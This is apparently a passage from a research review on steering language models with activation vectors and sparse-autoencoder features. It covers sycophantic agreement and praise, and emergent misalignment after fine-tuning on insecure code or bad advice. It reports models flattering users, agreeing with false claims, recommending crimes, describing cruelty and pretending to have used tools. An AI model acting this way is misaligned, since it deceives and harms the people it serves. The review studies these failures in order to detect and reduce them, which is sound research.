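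The features with the largest differences did not always steer best. Liu and colleagues took the top 100 and replaced the lower half with features chosen at random from ranks 50 to 150. In 32 attempts, some of the new sets steered better than the original. They attribute this to the SAE splitting a concept into several features, some of which rank low although they steer well. Adding close neighbours of the top features raised the success rate on toxicity in Llama from 80.8 to 85.3 per cent, though most gains were only a point or two. If different sets of features can steer about equally well, success with one set is weak evidence that its features are the trait's true components.

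Another approach is to weight features by how often they are active. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, scores how well a feature distinguishes two sets of text. If it is active on a share $p$ of one set and $q$ of the other, and $H$ is the binary entropy (the uncertainty of a yes-or-no outcome), the score is

$$j = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p) + H(q)}{2}$$

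A feature active on 10 per cent of one set and none of the other scores 0.052 bits. A feature active on 50 per cent of one set and 40 per cent of the other scores only 0.007 bits, although the difference is also 10 percentage points. At each step, the method adds the one feature that brings the predicted pattern of active features closest to the target. It excludes any feature that would move the model too far from general text.

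Morise tested this by steering models to ask a particular kind of question, such as one about causes or alternatives. In Llama-3.1-8B, it produced the intended kind more than 90 per cent of the time for four of the seven kinds. It did better on six of the seven than the method from *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (2025), which uses an SAE to clean up a trait vector. In Gemma-2-9B, it also beat an explicit instruction in the prompt for five of the seven. However, a kind of question is much narrower than a trait such as malice, and the main comparison was with another feature-based method rather than an undivided difference in means.

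## Sycophantic agreement and praise

Researchers can also split a trait into parts without an autoencoder, by dividing the behaviour into narrower kinds and computing a vector for each. Sycophancy suits this approach because it includes at least two behaviours, agreeing with a false claim and flattering the person who made it. A single disposition to please the user could produce both, or a model could represent them separately.

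### Three behaviours in one subtraction

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared three behaviours. Suppose a user says that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks what the model thinks. If the model answers 5, that is sycophantic agreement. If the user says 6 and the model answers 6, that is genuine agreement. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated praise of the user, such as "You are brilliant", whether or not the answer is right. With $c$ for the user's claim, $y$ for the model's answer and $y^*$ for the correct answer, the two kinds of agreement are

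$$\text{sycophantic: } y = c \neq y^*, \qquad \text{genuine: } y = c = y^*$$

A model that cannot subtract might agree with a wrong answer out of ignorance, so Vennemeyer and colleagues kept a problem only if the model knew the answer when no user had suggested one. The model had to answer correctly in at least 80 per cent of 50 attempts and assign the correct answer at least 2.7 times the probability of the next most likely answer.

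They built nine datasets, one of arithmetic and eight of simple facts, such as which country a city is in. Because they constructed both the claims and the answers, they could vary agreement, correctness and praise independently. They introduced the user as, for example, a mathematics professor, so that praise for a simple subtraction was clearly excessive. Neutral remarks such as "That's a passable question" served as controls. For each behaviour, they computed the difference between the mean activations at the end of answers with and without it.

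### Agreement splits in the middle layers

In Qwen3-30B, the vectors for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and partly recovered from layer 30. The praise vector's cosine with each of the other two stayed below 0.2 throughout. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

For example, a classifier in the early layers of Llama-3.3-70B, the largest of these models, told agreement from disagreement almost perfectly but mistook 42 per cent of sycophantic agreement for genuine agreement. In late layers it made this mistake only 7 per cent of the time. The middle and late layers therefore represent agreement with a true claim differently from agreement with a false one, even when the model's words are identical apart from the number.

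### Steering each behaviour

A low cosine alone does not prove that two behaviours have separate mechanisms, so Vennemeyer and colleagues also steered with each vector. The table gives the average change over all layers, in percentage points. The last column gives the larger of the changes in the other two behaviours.

| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
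|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

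In every row, the intended behaviour changed several times as much as the others. In Qwen3-30B, steering remained selective after the researchers removed the directions for the other two behaviours from the activations.

The unsteered models already knew the answers, so they almost never agreed with a false claim and almost always agreed with a true one. Steering could therefore only raise sycophantic agreement and lower genuine agreement. These results don't show whether steering can reduce sycophantic agreement in a model that has a lot of it without losing genuine agreement, which is what a developer would want.

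The measure of praise was also narrow. The model completed the phrase "you are" with an adjective, and a classifier rated how positive the result was. This measures praise of the person, but *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a follow-up study, found that most sycophantic praise exaggerates the quality of the user's contributions.

Agreement and praise could still have a common cause even though steering can change one without the other. Early in its computation, a model might form a signal for pleasing the user that raises both in ordinary conversation. Steering praise at a later point would then leave agreement unchanged. The constructed answers cannot reveal such a signal, because the researchers decided which of them contained praise.

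### Less artificial conversations

Vennemeyer and colleagues next tested Qwen3-30B on questions that invite common misconceptions, without first checking that it knew the answers. In one question, the user asks what lies beneath Denver Airport and suggests a secret military base. Without steering, 49.8 per cent of the model's answers agreed with misinformation and 6.2 per cent agreed with a true claim. Subtracting the sycophantic-agreement vector lowered these figures to 45.3 and 6.0 per cent. The reduction was small and mostly limited to agreement with misinformation, but genuine agreement was already too rare to fall much.

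They also used SYCON-Bench, a set of conversations in which the user keeps pressing a false belief over several turns. They computed new vectors from the model's responses in these conversations, so the test does not show that the arithmetic vectors transfer. Adding the sycophantic-agreement vector made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 for the genuine-agreement vector. But the two vectors increased the number of times the model changed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10 respectively. Neither vector affected praise. Praise is therefore more clearly separate from agreement here than the two kinds of agreement are from each other.

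### A vector that also reduces true agreement

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) reported a less encouraging result from testing both sides of each question. Buchan told Llama-3-8B to answer like a friend in casual conversation, and asked whether it agreed with two opposing statements on each of 25 topics. It agreed 100 per cent of the time that cats are better pets than dogs, and 95 per cent of the time that dogs are better pets than cats. It also agreed 90 per cent of the time that books are better than films, but only 16 per cent of the time with the reverse. A test using only the statement in favour of books would have counted this apparent preference as sycophancy.

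Buchan classed seven topics as sycophantic because the model agreed with both sides more than 60 per cent of the time. The steering vector, taken at layer 8 of 32, was the mean activation before answers that disagreed minus the mean before answers that agreed. Adding it reduced agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89 per cent. It also reduced agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 20 per cent over all six factual topics, and by 14 per cent where the model had initially agreed about as often as on the sycophantic topics.

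The sycophancy depended on the instruction to answer like a friend. With a neutral prompt, the model agreed with only 5 per cent of the statements on a sample of the sycophantic topics. However, steering had a larger side effect with the neutral prompt. At half the previous strength, it reduced agreement with three true statements from 100 to 70 per cent, compared with a drop from 100 to 97 per cent with the friendly prompt.

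Buchan also compared the activations before sycophantic and factual agreement. The two sets of activations varied along largely different dimensions, but the steering vector lay about equally within both. The ten main dimensions of each set contained 31 and 33 per cent of the vector's squared length. Buchan concludes that the model represents the two kinds of agreement differently and that this vector cannot target either one. The first part is uncertain because the statements also differed in topic. The sycophantic ones were mostly about things like pets, seasons and drinks, and the factual ones were about things like vaccines and the moon landing.

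If the vector has equal access to both kinds of agreement, it is puzzling that one fell by 89 per cent and the other by 14. Buchan argues that neither had more room to fall, because both started at similar rates, and suggests that the gap arises while the model writes its answer. But rates near 100 per cent can hide large differences in how strongly a model favours "yes". If the odds of "yes" are 20 to 1 for cats and 20,000 to 1 for a round Earth, the model will agree with both in nearly every trial. Dividing both odds by 200 would reduce agreement to 9 per cent for cats but leave it at 99 per cent for the Earth. The probabilities of the first word of the answer would show whether this happened.

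### Why the two studies differ

The studies subtracted different sets of examples, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Vennemeyer and colleagues included genuine agreement among the negative examples for sycophantic agreement, whereas Buchan contrasted all agreement with all disagreement. On the factual topics, the model mostly accepted true statements and rejected false ones, so nearly all its agreement there was genuine. Buchan's vector was therefore derived partly from genuine agreement, the behaviour it was meant to preserve.

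A simple model makes the difference precise. Suppose that an answer's activation contains $+a$ if the answer agrees with the user and $-a$ if it disagrees, plus $+t$ if it is correct and $-t$ if it is wrong, with $a$ and $t$ at right angles. If the four combinations are equally common, the method of Vennemeyer and colleagues gives

$$v_{\text{syc}} = \tfrac{4}{3}(a - t), \qquad v_{\text{gen}} = \tfrac{4}{3}(a + t), \qquad \cos(v_{\text{syc}}, v_{\text{gen}}) = \frac{\|a\|^2 - \|t\|^2}{\|a\|^2 + \|t\|^2}$$

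The cosine is close to 1 when the correctness component is weak and 0 when it is as strong as the agreement component. On this account, the fall from 0.99 to 0.07 in Qwen3-30B means that the correctness component grew from 7 to 93 per cent of the length of the agreement component. The model would need only one component for agreeing and another for being right, rather than a separate mechanism for each kind of agreement.

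The same two components can explain the steering results. Adding $a - t$ pushes the model towards agreeing and towards a wrong answer. If the user's claim is false, agreeing is the wrong answer, so the two effects reinforce each other. If the claim is true, they oppose each other and may cancel. Adding a vector that contains only $a$ increases agreement whether the claim is true or false, and subtracting it reduces agreement in both cases, as Buchan found.

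This explanation is untested. Researchers could check it by adding $v_{\text{syc}}$ while the model answers questions on which the user has expressed no opinion. The model should make more mistakes if the vector contains a correctness component, but the vector should have little effect if it represents only deference to the user.

Other differences between the studies may matter. Layer 8 is early in the model, where Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the two kinds of agreement had not yet separated. However, Buchan saw the same side effect at layer 16. Most of Buchan's sycophantic topics have no correct answer, so the distinction between sycophantic and genuine agreement does not apply to them in the same way.

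### How many kinds of agreement

The word "sycophancy" covers behaviours that researchers can steer separately, though each may still be a single direction. In Llama-3.3-70B, directions computed from arithmetic and from general factual claims had a cosine of 0.68, so they were not specific to one subject. A vector for sycophancy as a whole can also work, because the sum of an agreement vector and a praise vector of equal length and at right angles has a cosine of 0.71 with each and will change both.

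Sycophantic agreement may itself divide further, though this appears to depend on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared giving in on a fact with giving up a neutral position to endorse the user's opinion. The vectors for the two behaviours had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma-3-12B and −0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Gemma, either vector could steer both behaviours about equally well. In Llama, the fact vector changed its own behaviour by 22 points and the opinion vector by 59, but using each vector on the other behaviour produced changes of only 11 and 19 points.

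Using both vectors in Llama, each at its own strength, also reduced sycophancy more than using one combined vector. Among settings that did not produce too many unclear answers, the lowest sycophancy rates with two vectors were 9 per cent for facts and 7 per cent for opinions, compared with 11 and 14 per cent with the combined vector. Part of this gain may be because adjusting two strengths gives more chances to find a good setting than adjusting one.

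Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, replaced the outputs of individual attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B with the outputs the same heads produced when the user stated no opinion. They found a small set of early heads that carried the user's stated answer towards the point where the model chose its own. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same whether the user named a letter in a multiple-choice question or described the answer without using any of its words.

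When the user only asked "Are you sure?", the overlap fell to four of ten. Several of the heads specific to this case encoded the model's original correct answer and seemed to suppress it. The model can therefore reach the same wrong answer in different conversations either by promoting the user's answer or by weakening its own.

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, found no direction that reliably predicted whether two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters would abandon a correct answer under pressure. In a pilot with one model, they tested a vector on the same examples used to compute it, and it ranked a randomly chosen case of giving in above a case of holding firm 81 per cent of the time. On new questions, with more data, the best figures for the two models were 58 and 55 per cent, where 50 is chance. The same procedure perfectly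 detected whether the user had pushed back.

This does not contradict the larger-model results, because Aamir and Bin Adil read the activations before the model answered, whereas Vennemeyer and colleagues read them after an answer that already contained the agreement or praise. The residual stream may also be a poor place to look for sycophancy, since *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports more success with steering individual heads.

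### Sycophancy as a mixture of personality traits

Another proposal treats sycophancy as a weighted sum of broader traits. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, start from HEXACO, a psychological model with six traits: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. Their simplest example is

$$v_{\text{sycophancy}} \approx \hat v_{\text{agreeableness}} - \hat v_{\text{conscientiousness}}$$

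They also suggest combinations of narrower traits. For instance, flexibility plus sentimentality minus inquisitiveness should give deferential agreement, and social self-esteem plus patience minus modesty should give flattery.

These recipes are hypotheses. Jain and colleagues computed vectors for sycophancy and the six traits in four models with up to 3 billion parameters and compared them by cosine similarity, but did not steer with any of the sums. Sycophancy was closest to extraversion and had little or no similarity to conscientiousness, which counts against their simplest example. Extraverted and sycophantic answers may both sound enthusiastic, so the similarity could come from tone.

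In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people's ratings of chatbots' sycophancy correlated with perceived agreeableness at 0.47 and with perceived extraversion at 0.27. These ratings describe how answers come across to readers, and a model could give that impression without a separate internal direction for agreeableness.

In a second study, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, used trait recipes to write three characters for Gemma-2-9B: one that agrees out of warmth, one that seeks approval and one that fears conflict. The model played each character in 948 situations. From layer 14 onwards, its activations distinguished the characters perfectly, while a classifier given only the answers was right 58 per cent of the time. However, each character had its own system prompt, which alone could make the activations easy to tell apart. Without these prompts, activations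 still distinguished situations designed to elicit the three kinds of sycophancy with 96.7 per cent accuracy, but the situations also differed in wording.

The three kinds of sycophancy shared a dominant direction and differed along weaker ones. Adding eight directions to the neutral model recovered 98 per cent of the change in behaviour for approval-seeking, 86 per cent for warmth and 40 per cent for fear of conflict. Removing such directions had little effect, so the model could evidently produce the behaviour without them. Jain and colleagues have not yet used steering to turn one kind into another. Their experiment started from descriptions of characters, so it did not test whether adding separately computed trait vectors produces sycophancy.

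The closest causal evidence comes from steering models towards roles. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B with vectors for a sceptic, a judge and a devil's advocate. On average, these vectors reduced sycophancy 68 per cent as much as a purpose-built sycophancy vector in Gemma and 98 per cent as much in Qwen, although their cosine similarities with that vector were below 0.17 in absolute value. Random vectors also reduced sycophancy in Qwen, so part of the effect there was not specific to the roles.

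Steering Gemma towards a peacekeeper, a pacifist or a collaborator had small and inconsistent effects on sycophancy. If sycophancy were largely agreeableness, all three vectors should have increased it. Qwen was a poor test because it already gave the sycophantic answer 84 per cent of the time. These roles are only rough substitutes for agreeableness, but the result does not support the mixture proposal.

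A direct test of whether the sycophancy vector is a combination of six other trait vectors would be fairly easy. Unlike a full SAE dictionary, six vectors span so little of a 4,096-dimensional space that their best combination would typically have a cosine of only about 0.04 with a random vector. A close fit to the sycophancy vector would therefore be informative, provided the vectors did not share a prompt format or tone. Researchers could then steer with the fitted sum and check whether it changes agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims and praise in the same way as the original vector.

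## Villain, manipulation and cruelty features in misaligned models

A prompt can bring out a trait, but a model can also acquire one during training. Researchers can then compare the same model with and without the trait.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that contained security flaws. Afterwards the model praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when they presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, so the flaws alone did not cause it.

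*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same effect after training on wrong advice in eight subjects, from health to mathematics. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Emergent misalignment provides another way to test the two views. If malice is one direction, training on different bad datasets should push a model along the same vector, and the models should differ only in how malicious they are. If it is a combination of features, different datasets should strengthen different features and lead to different kinds of misbehaviour.

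### Ten features in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o as it was before chat training. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts and ranked the features by how much their average strength increased after fine-tuning. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at most 10 per cent of answers incoherent. Subtracting these features also reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

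The strongest of the ten was a "toxic persona" feature. In web text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it was active on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), especially those that ask the model to play a character. Steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain. Six of the other nine features were related to sarcasm: sarcastic advice, satire, sarcasm in fiction, "what not to do", understatement and scathing reviews. The last three were active on conflict in fiction, miscellaneous fiction and first-person narrative.

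Most of these labels describe a kind of text rather than a motive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the many kinds of character a model learns from its original training data. Some, such as villains and satirists, would plausibly give terrible advice. Strengthening those characters makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more likely, but it also brings out the characters' other habits in unrelated conversations.

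Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal actions but not make more factual errors, whereas steering with the satire feature did produce factual errors. A single underlying quantity could explain this only if illegal recommendations began at a lower level of it than factual errors, and the satire feature raised it more than the toxic persona feature did.

The fine-tuned models also misbehaved in different ways. Those trained on obviously wrong advice gave more satirical or absurd answers than those trained on subtly wrong advice. The feature for sarcasm in fiction, which had the strongest effect on such answers, was also more active in the first group, while subtly wrong advice tended to strengthen the understatement feature. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control and less likely to give incorrect answers. No model's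 pattern of misbehaviour matched the pattern produced by any single feature. The link between sarcasm and absurd answers is based on one training run per dataset, but the features do seem to vary separately across models, as the combination view predicts.

On the other hand, the rise in a single feature, the toxic persona feature, perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones across these datasets. It also rose when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, even though those models scored zero for misalignment. But a feature can detect misalignment very well without being the whole mechanism behind it. When Wang and colleagues studied models that had learned to cheat on programming tests, steering with the toxic persona feature did not make GPT-4o more likely to pretend that it had used a tool, but steering with a separate "deception" feature did.

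The ten decoder directions were more similar to each other than random features are, and the sarcasm features were the most similar. Some of them may therefore be pieces of one concept that a very large SAE has split.

### Features that weaken

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 features that had weakened most after training on bad advice. Several of them restored normal behaviour when added back. Most of the ten strongest respond to advice, explanations or answers to questions.

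The feature that weakened most is normally active on explanatory web pages and at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Adding it brought the misalignment score of every fine-tuned model below 1 per cent, and fewer than 1 per cent of the answers were incoherent. The other features that reduced misalignment all made the answers less coherent.

Many of the features that best restored alignment had only a limited ability to make the original GPT-4o misaligned when researchers subtracted them, but the toxic persona and sarcasm features could both cause misalignment and reverse it. OpenAI therefore describes the persona features as drivers of misalignment and the assistant features as protection against it.

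This asymmetry counts against the simplest one-direction view, in which becoming less like an assistant and becoming more like a villain are the same movement. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model can respond nonlinearly to steering. The original GPT-4o may be so far from behaving maliciously that removing one feature is not enough to make it do so, while a fine-tuned model may be close enough to normal behaviour for one feature to restore it.

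### The same comparison in two open models

A smaller study from May 2025 looked for similar features in two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It went as follows.

1. The researchers fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice.
2. They gave the original and fine-tuned versions the same medical questions and recorded the activation at the last token before the answer.
3. At each layer, they subtracted the original model's mean activation from the fine-tuned model's.
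4. They computed the cosine between this difference and each of the 131,072 decoder directions in an SAE, and kept the 200 features with the highest values.
5. They steered with each feature on 32 questions that offered one aligned and one misaligned answer, and measured how far the probability of the misaligned answer moved.
6. They chose the layer where steering had strong effects (layer 11 in Llama and 15 in Qwen), had Claude label the features there, and selected ten per model that seemed relevant to misalignment.

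Even a random vector has 200 nearest features, so the fourth step alone proves little. But the procedure improves on subtracting safe answers from harmful ones because it uses activations from just before the model answers, so the vector cannot simply reflect the subjects of harmful answers. It can still reflect what the model is about to write. For example, one feature in Llama was active on the opening quotation mark of discriminatory remarks.

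Several features produced recognisable kinds of malice. In Llama, an "evil persona" feature was active on jailbreaks that ask for an evil character. When the researchers steered the model with this feature and offered it one wish, it asked for an attack on a nuclear power plant. For a dinner party with historical figures, it picked guests including Hitler, Stalin and the serial killer Ted Bundy. A "psychological manipulation" feature was active on texts about gaslighting and coercive relationships. When steered with that feature, the model said that as ruler of the world it would isolate disobedient people from their friends and tell them that any disagreement was their own fault.

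In Qwen, a cruelty feature made the model describe the pleasure of watching people suffer. Another feature was active on fictional villains such as Sauron from *The Lord of the Rings*, and a third on sarcastic phrases.

Other features on the list are not malicious. A "nonsense" feature in Llama produced a money-making plan that began with folding a paper clip 17 times to open a rift to an ice cream parlour. An "opposite" feature was active on antonyms and on jailbreaks that tell a model to reverse its normal behaviour. Nonsense, reversal and cruelty have little in common except that a helpful assistant avoids all three. Training on bad medical advice had evidently changed more than the model's malice, so "evil" would be a misleading name for the whole difference vector.

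The researchers then ablated the ten selected features at the chosen layer of each fine-tuned model. The models gave far fewer misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions, and their answers stayed coherent, so the misalignment depended partly on these features. The misalignment that remained may come from other features, other layers or the part of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct. This test does not show whether misalignment is a single direction or a combination of features, because ablating ten features that each overlap with a single direction would also remove part of that direction.

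More surprisingly, the selected features also became stronger after training on good medical advice, though less than after bad advice. A feature that strengthens during training on bad advice therefore does not necessarily cause misalignment. The researchers suggested, with very low confidence, that chat training suppresses these features and that any further training slightly reverses this. Whatever the reason, subtracting the original model leaves some general effects of fine-tuning in the difference vector. Subtracting a model trained on good advice instead would remove many of them.

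### Comparing bad advice with good advice

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models on bad medical, legal or security advice, and fine-tuned a second version of each on good advice about the same subject. They used an SAE to measure the average strength of each feature in both versions, then subtracted the good-advice average from the bad-advice average, rather than ranking features by cosine. The features that were stronger in the bad-advice versions included jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay, but most of the top 200 had no clear connection to misalignment.

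The researchers chose 126 candidate features, mostly by their labels, and steering with 25 of them made a normally behaved model misaligned. In three of the models, they also steered with 50 features picked at random from the 200 that had changed most. These random features produced misaligned answers at most 0.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for the chosen candidates. Three of the four features that caused misalignment in Llama had already appeared in the 2025 study, which used the same SAEs but selected features differently.

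In Gemma 3 27B, a single direction, a feature for harmful jailbreak personas, made 62 per cent of answers misaligned, while fine-tuning on bad advice made at most 35 per cent misaligned. In Gemma 2 9B, however, the three strongest features produced different answers to the same prompt. One led to demands for worship, another to strict rules about the roles of men and women, and the third to speeches calling for mass mobilisation.

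How much a feature had increased did not predict how well it steered the model, so its weight in the decomposition of a trait vector is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour.

The features that were best at causing misalignment were not always the best at removing it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the strongest one did not restore normal behaviour across all three subjects. Adding back a weakened feature was about as effective as subtracting a strengthened one. In Llama, a feature for statements about the assistant's role reduced misalignment after medical training from 23 per cent to under 2 per cent.

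### A shared misalignment direction

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence for a single direction. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, Soligo's group subtracted a fine-tuned model's mean activation on aligned answers from its mean activation on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting vector to an aligned model made it misaligned, and ablating it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that vectors from models trained on different datasets had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

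The transfer between models is especially important because, if each dataset had produced misalignment through its own features, ablating a vector from one model should have done little in another. But Soligo and colleagues also found separate vectors for particular kinds of misalignment, so their results do not rule out narrower components.

Later work suggests that part of the mechanism is shared as well. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They ranked each model's attention heads by how far each head moved the activation along that model's misalignment direction. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three models.

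They then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 39 to 23 per cent in the medical model, from 51 to 13 per cent in the financial model and from 42 to 11 per cent in the sports model. Replacing random heads in the same layers had much less effect. However, they computed all three directions from the same 50 pairs of answers, which the medical model had written. That may have made the directions, and therefore the rankings, more alike.

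Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for a shared structure in Qwen2.5-14B before any misalignment training. The model read the same text twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as carefully cautious, so the difference in activations reflected only what the model had been told about the speaker. Nadaf built a four-dimensional subspace of such differences for each of medicine, finance, sports and code. Any two of these subspaces overlapped by about half on a measure based on squared cosines, compared with less than 0.1 per cent for random subspaces.

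Removing the shared subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5 per cent. But the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour in its training data, so it may have lost the ability to portray any reckless speaker. When Nadaf removed the subspace after fine-tuning instead, only about 36 per cent of the misalignment disappeared. The domains share a great deal, but across several dimensions, and a fine-tuned model may also express misalignment in other ways, so these results fit neither view in its strict form.

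### Where the shared direction fails

These fine-tuned models had mostly learned from bad advice in a question-and-answer format. Li and colleagues tested whether the misalignment direction stays the same when the format changes. In some cases they rewrote a dataset as code while keeping its content. For example, they turned advice about blood donation into a programming task containing the same wrong medical rule. The table gives the average cosine similarities between misalignment directions from different fine-tuned versions of the same model.

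| Model | Training datasets compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic tastes as code | −0.12 |

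Conversational datasets gave similar directions even when their subjects were unrelated, but rewriting the same medical advice as code lowered the cosine similarity to 0.46. Part of the shared direction therefore seems to come from the format.

An ablation experiment makes it less likely that the cosines are low because the directions from the code models are mostly noise. In the Olmo model trained on medical advice, 4.5 per cent of answers were misaligned. Ablating the model's own direction lowered this to 1.3 per cent, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3 per cent. Ablating a noise direction should have had little effect. One possible explanation, which Li and colleagues did not test, is that the insecure-code direction partly represents the difference between prose and code. Models trained on insecure code often answer ordinary questions with code,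 and graders do not count such answers as misaligned.

Li and colleagues also found that a fine-tuned model was most malicious on prompts whose activations resembled its training data. The rank correlation between distance from the training data and malice averaged −0.73. Models simply told to be evil did not show this pattern consistently. Emergent misalignment therefore differs from switching on one evil character for every prompt.

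*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports a related experiment in which the training data was itself aligned. The misalignment vectors from different domains had even less in common in this experiment. They were nearly perpendicular, and the paper concludes that no single "evilness" vector explains them.

### "Evil" during pretraining

If fine-tuning strengthens characters that a model already has, vectors for them should be detectable before any chat training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for vectors for four traits in 17 versions of OLMo-3-7B saved during pretraining. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining. The vector for "evil" reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end.

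The earliest "evil" vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, yet vectors from early in pretraining could still steer the finished chat model. This supports the idea that later training adjusts existing traits instead of creating them. But the direction kept changing, and so did the kind of evil in the texts used to compute it; sadism became more common early in pretraining. In a second model, Apertus-8B, many of the earlier vectors had almost no effect on the chat version.

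Moskvoretskii and colleagues derived "evil" vectors from character descriptions, dialogues and stories, and also tested each vector on all three kinds of text. The table gives the increase in evil on a 100-point scale.

| Source of the vector | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogues | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
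| Stories | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |

Each vector had its largest effect on dialogues and its smallest on stories, regardless of the kind of text it came from. The vector from dialogues was the weakest of the three at making dialogues evil. The vectors differ in the kind of evil they bring out, such as violence from wounded pride or harm in the name of ideals, but they look like versions of the same thing when judged only by the amount of evil.

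### One finding at two resolutions?

The same may be true of emergent misalignment. Suppose that an SAE has features for a toxic persona, sarcasm and understatement, with directions $p$, $s$ and $u$ of length 1 and at right angles. Training on obviously wrong advice and on subtly wrong advice might change the activations by

$$v_1 = 4p + 2s + u, \qquad v_2 = 4p + s + 2u$$

The cosine between these invented vectors is 20/21, or about 0.95. Researchers comparing the vectors would correctly report a shared misalignment direction, and those comparing feature strengths would also be right to report that one model is more sarcastic and the other more given to understatement. A cosine of 0.8 leaves even more room for differences, because the part of one vector perpendicular to the other is 60 per cent as long as the whole vector.

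This reading probably fits the evidence best for models trained on bad advice. Their vectors overlap strongly, and the same persona features tend to become more active in all of them, but in proportions that vary with the type of misbehaviour. The reading fits models trained on insecure code less well, since even the broad direction can differ. It also doesn't explain why adding assistant features can restore normal behaviour even though subtracting them rarely causes misalignment.

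The match between the two findings is also partly inferred, because Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, whereas Soligo and colleagues compared misaligned and aligned answers from smaller open models. A direct test would use both methods on one model. Researchers could remove the component along the shared direction from the toxic persona and satire features, then steer with what is left of each. If these remainders still led to different kinds of misbehaviour, the features would have effects beyond their overlap with the shared direction.

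## How features are labelled and how labels fail

The evidence that misalignment has several components depends heavily on names such as "toxic persona" and "sarcasm". Researchers add these names after an SAE has found the features, usually with the help of a language model. If the names are wrong, a trait may still be a combination of features, but not of the ones the names describe.

### Labels from activating texts

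The usual method was first developed for neurons, the units inside a network's layers. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. GPT-4 was given passages on which a neuron was active and wrote a short explanation to serve as its label. It then predicted how active the neuron would be on each token of a text, using only that explanation. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real values, a measure now called simulation scoring.

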